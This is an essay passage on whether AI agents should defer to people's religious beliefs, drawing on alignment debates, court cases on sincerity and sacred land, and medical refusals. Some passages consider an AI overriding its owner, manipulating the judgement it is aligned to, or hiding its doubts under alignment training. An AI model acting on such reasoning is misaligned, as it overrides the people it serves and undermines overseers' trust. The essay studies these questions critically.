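Another commenter imagined an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers but has no chance to explain how, and suggested that it should buy the ticket even if its owner would object. Demski replied that this depends on what the owner thinks of the AI. If she thinks it is reliable about lottery tickets, she will approve of its buying one whenever it is sure. If she has good reason to think it is deluded, she has no reason to want it to act on its delusions. The drawback of this approach is that in the second case the AI will pass up a winning ticket. A patient dealing with an AI that is 99.9% sure about God is in much the same position as the owner.

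The same commenter raised the more serious difficulty that if an AI improves on its owner's judgement by explaining plans until she approves of them, it is aligned to a judgement it can manipulate. A road agent that followed the villagers' beliefs could get its straight road by changing those beliefs. Policy alignment would rule out persuasion that the villagers, as they are now, would object to, but it doesn't remove the danger.

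Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", said that whether an AI should use his probabilities or its own depends on what probabilities are. If they measure something objective, he would want the AI to use its greater intellect to find the right ones. If they only express how much he cares about each possible world, the AI should perhaps use his. Whether the patient will lose eternal life seems to be an objective question, which favours using the AI's credence on Dai's first reading. But the AI's greater intellect is of little help if it has no better method than the patient for answering that question.

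A third commenter proposed a compromise in which the AI uses its own beliefs but asks the person when the result differs too much from what they would approve. The gap between +9 and −890 is large enough that the AI would ask, and the patient would say no. The compromise therefore works only if the AI must accept her answer, which means it needs consent in the disputed cases.

### Whether alignment has to include heaven

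Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist and an atheist, argued in 2022 that alignment researchers had mostly overlooked religion. More than 80% of living people are religious to some degree, and many of them get their most important values from their religion. Miller reasoned that if alignment means alignment with human values, it has to include religious values. He thought researchers missed this because so few people around them were religious. In a 2019 survey of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk, 86% of respondents described themselves as atheist, agnostic or non-religious.

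Miller doubted that the problem would disappear as religion declined, because the most religious countries tend to have the highest birth rates. He also thought religious values might be harder than others for a machine to learn. An AI can get feedback on whether it delivered the right pizza, but not on whether it helped a Muslim reach paradise. A devout Buddhist asked about his preferences might say that he wants to stop having preferences. Miller concluded that researchers who could not align AI with such values would not have solved the alignment problem, though he put no more than 70% confidence in any of his arguments.

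The missing signal is a problem mainly for an AI that aims at salvation directly. An assistant that reminds a Muslim of the prayer times, finds him halal food and never schedules meetings for him during Friday prayers can check that it has done what he asked. He is responsible for the connection between these acts and paradise, and may prefer that. Miller's argument is therefore a better reason for an AI to act on people's religious beliefs than for building an AI that tries to get people into heaven.

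Dai replied to Miller with the opposite worry, that an AI might align "blindly" with religious values and, because people seem to value faith, lock them into their current beliefs. He tentatively suggested that if researchers came to understand what good reasoning is, an AI could encourage people to reason well. He expected this would eventually lead them to abandon false religious beliefs. Miller objected that this would no longer be alignment but moral enhancement or, less kindly, indoctrination.

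Dai distinguished indoctrination, which promotes particular conclusions, from his own proposal, which he called metaphilosophical paternalism and which would promote only ways of reasoning. It would have to wait until someone had worked out what good philosophical reasoning consists of, and he thought nobody was close. Miller answered that believers would disagree about the method too, since some rank revelation above observation and tradition above open-mindedness. Dai expected that in practice institutions would use AI for political indoctrination. Miller thought AI systems would probably either align with people's existing values, including religious ones, or promote values that powerful elites had approved.

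Neither danger follows from carrying out a believer's wishes. The hospital's AI can respect today's refusal without doing anything to make the patient refuse again next year. It is harder when a believer asks for the lock, for example by telling her assistant to keep all criticism of her church out of her news. Adults may choose what they read, so the assistant can reasonably agree. But it should let her lift the filter whenever she likes, and if she asks about the criticism, it shouldn't pretend there is none.

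In December 2025, Dai argued that the conflict might be more fundamental, between aligning an AI and making it good at philosophy. Philosophers have not settled what values are, so a competent AI should be unsure too. Some of the possibilities count against full obedience to people. If there are objective moral truths, for instance, perhaps an AI should follow them when humans get them wrong. An AI that takes this possibility seriously can't be certain that serving humans is right. Dai feared that alignment training would therefore suppress or distort this reasoning. The AI might settle on the view that there are no moral truths because that view fits its training best, or it might hide its doubts.

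A God whose commands outrank human wishes raises the same difficulty. An AI with some credence in such a God can't be certain that it should always do as people ask, so training it to obey might push it to deny that such a God exists, whatever the evidence. Post-training seems to have made some models' answers more secular, but no one has shown that this conflict is the reason.

One reply to Dai was that developers could build one system to study philosophy without acting on it, and others that only follow instructions. Obedience may also not require certainty. Civil servants carry out policies they think are probably mistaken, because they think an office where everyone followed their own conscience would work worse. An AI could likewise defer in its actions while unsure whether deference is always right. Dai's argument is more troubling when the stakes are high, because a small doubt can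 then outweigh a general habit of deferring.

### Sincerity in American courts

Courts and governments have long had to act on beliefs they can't check. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Ballard* (1944) arose from the "I Am" movement. Guy Ballard, his wife Edna and son Donald had told followers that a divine being, Saint Germain, had chosen the family as messengers, and that they could heal incurable diseases. After Guy's death, prosecutors charged Edna, Donald and others in the movement with using the mail to defraud people through eighteen false claims.

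The trial judge told the jurors to ignore whether the claims were true and to decide only whether the defendants honestly believed them. The jury found that they did not. An appeal court ordered a new trial because it thought the jury should have considered the truth of the claims as well. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the First Amendment's guarantee of religious freedom bars juries from deciding that question. It reasoned that if one jury could find Saint Germain's messages false, another could find the miracles of the New Testament false. The Court also repeated an older distinction between the freedom to believe, which is absolute, and the freedom to act, which cannot be. It sent the case back to the appeal court to consider the defendants' other arguments.

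Two dissents show how hard it is to judge whether a belief is sincere without judging whether it is true. Chief Justice Stone thought that if a man claimed to have shaken hands with Saint Germain in San Francisco on a certain day, prosecutors could prove that he had never been to the city. Justice Jackson asked how the government could show that people knew something was false without showing that it was false. An AI that tested the villagers' sincerity would face the same problem, so it would do better to look at their conduct, such as whether they made offerings at the graves long before anyone planned a road.

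In *Thomas v. Review Board of the Indiana Employment Security Division* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court applied a similar test to a foundry worker. Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, had made sheet steel until his employer moved him to a department that built turrets for tanks. He quit, and Indiana refused him unemployment pay. The state's highest court found his position unclear, partly because he was willing to make steel that might end up in a tank. A friend and fellow Witness at the foundry saw nothing unscriptural in working on turrets.

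The Supreme Court held that Indiana had to pay. It wrote that religious beliefs "need not be acceptable, logical, consistent, or comprehensible to others" to deserve protection. Thomas had drawn a line between sheet steel and turrets, and it was not for judges to tell him the line was in the wrong place. They had to decide only whether he quit because he honestly believed his religion forbade the work. Indiana could still have won by showing that it had a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it, but the Court found its reasons too weak.

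### A road through sacred land

In *Lyng v. Northwest Indian Cemetery Protective Association* (1988), a case very similar to the burial ground one, the U.S. Supreme Court gave a different answer. It ruled that the Constitution allowed the Forest Service to finish a 75-mile road in northern California by paving six miles through the Chimney Rock area, where Yurok, Karok and Tolowa people held rituals that needed privacy, silence and an undisturbed landscape. A study that the Forest Service commissioned had found that any available route would do serious and irreparable damage to the sacred areas, and had recommended leaving the road unfinished. The Forest Service had instead chosen a route as far as possible from the ritual sites.

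Nobody in the case disputed that the beliefs were sincere or that the road would badly affect the religion. The Court reasoned that the government would only be using its own land, not forcing anyone to act against their beliefs or penalising them for their worship. It compared the road with a Social Security number that, according to two parents, would rob their small daughter of her spirit. Judges could not determine whether either belief was true, so they could not weigh one spiritual harm against the other.

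The Court split five to three. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Needs Outweigh Those of Religions, Court Rules* quotes Justice O'Connor's view that government could not operate if it had to satisfy every citizen's religious needs. Justice Brennan dissented, arguing that coercion is a poor measure of the harm, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Lyng v. Northwest Indian Cemetery Protective Association (1988)*. A later law-review note, *Free Exercise Claims Over Indigenous Sacred Sites*, calls the Court's treatment of such sites "fatal both in theory and in fact". Congress protected the area as wilderness in 1990, and the road was never finished.

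In both *Thomas* and *Lyng*, the judges declined to rule on whether a belief was true. The believer won in *Thomas* and the believers lost in *Lyng* because the cases differed in who was entitled to decide. A worker decides which jobs his conscience allows, and a government ordinarily decides what to build on its land. An agent told to "stay neutral" about the ancestors would therefore still not know where to put the road until someone told it whether the village or the government has the final say over the land. The agent also shouldn't copy the Court's refusal to weigh harms, because many of them would occur whether or not spirits exist, and the Forest Service's own study had described what living people would lose.

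### A beating heart and a one-eyed guardian

American states generally allow doctors to declare death when either the heart and breathing have stopped for good or the whole brain has. Some people, including many Orthodox Jews, believe that a person whose heart still beats is alive. New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Death not declared in violation of individual's religious beliefs* (2023) bars a doctor from declaring brain death if the doctor has reason to think that doing so would violate the patient's religious beliefs. The doctor must then wait until the heart and breathing stop. New Jersey also protects the patient's insurance cover, as the Organ Donation Alliance's *Uniform Anatomical Gift Act (UAGA) & Uniform Determination of Death Act (UDDA)* explains. No other state has this exemption, according to WHYY's *Proposed bill would end government role in determining brain death*.

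Doctors in California declared a thirteen-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, brain-dead in 2013. Her family, who are Christians, moved her to New Jersey, where she was legally alive and stayed on a ventilator until 2018, although she was still legally dead in California. New Jersey's legislators had exempted people with religious objections from the brain-death test, without having to decide when the soul leaves the body. Even under this exemption, no belief can postpone a declaration of death once the heart has stopped for good.

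New Zealand officials altered a highway in response to a local Māori group's belief in a taniwha, a spiritual creature that many Māori regard as a guardian. In November 2002 the road agency, Transit New Zealand, stopped work on 100 metres of State Highway 1 after the group, Ngati Naho, objected that the road would cross the swamp home of Karu Tahi, a one-eyed taniwha. According to the NZ Herald's *Taniwha road gets all clear*, engineers would make the embankment steeper so that it covered less of the swamp, and redirect the drainage to keep the rest from drying out. The changes would cost an extra NZ$15,000 to NZ$20,000 and would not affect the four lanes. The group received no payment, and its spokesman was pleased. *Taniwha today*, an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, says that the agency agreed to partially reroute the highway, which suggests a larger change than the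 engineers described.

The agency's project manager justified the expense by the site's "environmental and cultural value". Taxpayers who didn't believe in taniwha could accept this translation, and the road agent might use one like it. It succeeded partly because the lair was small and the change was cheap. Te Ara also mentions that people opposed a prison at Ngāwhā because of another taniwha, Takauere. A steeper embankment could not meet that objection, and the government opened the prison in 2005.

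### Witches and children

So far the believers have mostly asked to be left alone, or for something that burdened others little. But a sincere belief does not justify making someone else suffer. Suppose children in a village keep dying, and a man asks the agent to help him drive out an old woman he accuses of killing them by witchcraft. He is 90% sure. He thinks expelling her would save five more children. He values each child's life at 1,000 units and the harm to her at 500, so by his beliefs the expulsion is worth 0.9 × 5,000 − 500 = +4,000. If the agent gives the accusation one chance in 10,000, the expulsion is worth 0.0001 × 5,000 − 500 = −499.5 by its beliefs.

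Policy alignment with the accuser alone would lead the agent to recommend expelling the woman, and so would a rule of deferring to every sincere belief. The agent should refuse, because she would suffer if the accuser is wrong, and she has not agreed to take that risk. Even if she confessed, she might have done so only out of fear.

An institution can protect people accused of witchcraft without ruling on whether witchcraft is real. During the Salem trials of 1692, judges in Massachusetts accepted testimony that a defendant's ghostly shape had attacked the witness. The next year a new court stopped convicting people on such testimony, and juries acquitted almost everyone still awaiting trial. Many of the judges still believed in witches, but they had decided that nobody should hang on evidence the accused could not rebut.

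Children are a harder case because their parents usually speak for them. Suppose the bleeding patient is four years old and her parents refuse the blood. They hold the beliefs and values in the earlier table, so they also put the transfusion at −890. They refuse out of love. But an adult's refusal has authority because it is her own decision, and a four-year-old hasn't made one. In a 1944 case about a girl who distributed religious magazines, the U.S. Supreme Court remarked that parents may make martyrs of themselves but not of their children. Judges regularly order transfusions for the children of Witnesses.

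The usual argument for ordering a child's blood transfusion over her parents' religious objections is that she can later choose or leave their faith only if she survives. The parents could answer that losing eternal life is even more final than death. But on many accounts of sin, a child bears no guilt for what a court does to her, so she might not lose eternal life through a forced transfusion.

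The line is less clear for older children. In 1990 an English judge ordered transfusions for a 15-year-old boy with leukaemia, even though he shared his parents' objection and explained it intelligently. When he turned 18, he refused further transfusions and died. A hospital's AI shouldn't settle such a case by itself, but it can warn staff early enough for a judge to hear from the child.

### Dissenters and rival claims

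Deferring to "the villagers" assumes that they agree. One of them may think the ancestors are gone, or may want the short road because her son has asthma and the hospital is on the other side of the ground. Elders often speak for a community, and an AI that listens only to them may add to their power.

*Thomas* gives a clear answer when each person can act separately. Thomas could quit while his friend went on building turrets, and neither had to convince the other. For the same reason, a hospital's AI shouldn't withhold blood merely because a patient is recorded as a Jehovah's Witness. Some Witnesses accept transfusions, and one who does may not want to say so in front of her family, so someone should ask her in private. New Jersey's exemption likewise depends on the patient's own beliefs, but doctors may learn about these from relatives, who could report their own beliefs instead.

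The road can take only one route, so the villagers can't each choose separately. The agent can at least report the disagreement instead of averaging their views, and ask the village to decide by a method its members accept. A secret ballot would help people who are afraid to contradict the elders. It wouldn't protect a woman who loses the vote and whose mother is buried on the route, but a precaution might, such as moving that grave by hand with the rites she wants.

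Deference gives even less guidance when two communities make incompatible claims to one site. In Ayodhya, India, many Hindus believe that the god Ram was born where a mosque stood from the sixteenth century until a mob destroyed it in 1992. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that it could not decide ownership by faith. It looked instead at evidence of who had used and possessed the land, so it did not have to rule on where Ram was born. It awarded the site to the Hindu side for a temple and ordered the government to provide five acres elsewhere for a mosque. But evidence of possession can favour whichever group had the power to keep the other out, and many Muslims thought the result rewarded the mob.

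Groups with competing claims to a sacred site can sometimes share it. At the tomb in Hebron where Jews and Muslims both believe Abraham is buried, each group has its own part of the building, and each has the whole building for ten days a year. Israel imposed this arrangement after a massacre, and neither side is happy with it. An agent can propose a timetable or a boundary, but neither would settle a dispute in which one group believes the dead must never be moved and the other believes they must be taken home. In that case, the agent needs some other reason to prefer one claim.

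### When other people bear the cost

These cases suggest that deference should weaken as the harm to others grows. The patient's refusal mainly affects her, though her family will grieve. Accommodating the taniwha cost taxpayers a small sum. A detour that slowed every ambulance would do much more harm, and expelling the old woman would ruin her life.

It is hard to decide who counts as "others". The villagers say the straight road would harm their ancestors, who have not agreed to it either. The accuser says he is protecting children. If the agent counts every harm that some believer reports, the limit will protect nobody, because the accuser can always report a greater harm. But counting only the harms that everyone recognises would already favour the officials' view of what exists.

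The second rule is still better for deciding when the agent may override someone, because a person who has to give up her home or her safety is owed a reason she could examine and dispute. But under this rule the ancestors never count as victims in their own right, which is a real drawback. An agent that wants to protect them at the abandoned burial ground has to rely on its own credence that they exist.

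Before overriding anyone, the agent should look for a way to remove the harm to others without interfering with the belief. If a man with infectious tuberculosis refuses treatment on religious grounds, health authorities can isolate him without forcing him to take the drugs. If the detour adds ten minutes to the trip to hospital, the government could station an ambulance on the village's side of the hill. If it can't afford one and people are likely to die, the village should lose its veto but keep its say over how the contractors treat the graves.

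### Saying what it thinks

An AI that acts in deference to people's beliefs can still have its own opinion of them, and sometimes people will want to hear it. Jackson kept opinion and action apart in his *Ballard* dissent. He wrote that he could see nothing in the defendants' teachings but "humbug", and that he would gladly have agreed to convict them if it set no precedent. But he wanted to dismiss the charges because he thought the government had no business examining other people's faiths.

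Under their developers' rules, assistants don't volunteer opinions on such questions by default. This suits a patient who has refused a blood transfusion and may have hours to live, because she doesn't need an unrequested opinion on whether she will go to heaven. If she asks the AI whether it thinks she would lose eternal life by accepting one, it could decline to answer, as a nurse might. It shouldn't claim to share her belief, because that would deceive her about the most important thing in her life.

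The AI can also answer her, perhaps by first saying that her decision stands and the doctors know about it, so she doesn't have to win an argument to keep her refusal. Then it could tell her that it thinks the loss is unlikely, that it has no special knowledge of what God wants, and that people who have studied the Bible all their lives disagree about the verses on blood. After that, the AI should drop the subject unless she changes her mind, in which case the staff should make sure in private that the new decision is hers.

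One argument for always declining to give an opinion is that a model's opinion might reach every Witness in every hospital that uses it, usually when they are ill and frightened, whereas one doctor's reaches only a few patients. But a patient who doesn't know that the AI doubts her belief can't allow for that doubt when it summarises the risks of going without blood. If the AI gives its view only when asked, and briefly, it keeps most of the benefit of candour and limits the pressure on patients.

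The villagers might ask the road agent the same kind of question before they trust it with a map of the graves. The agent could answer that it thinks the ancestors are probably not there, but that its view will not reduce the village's say over the route. The second statement has to be true, so the officials have to agree to this before the agent says it.
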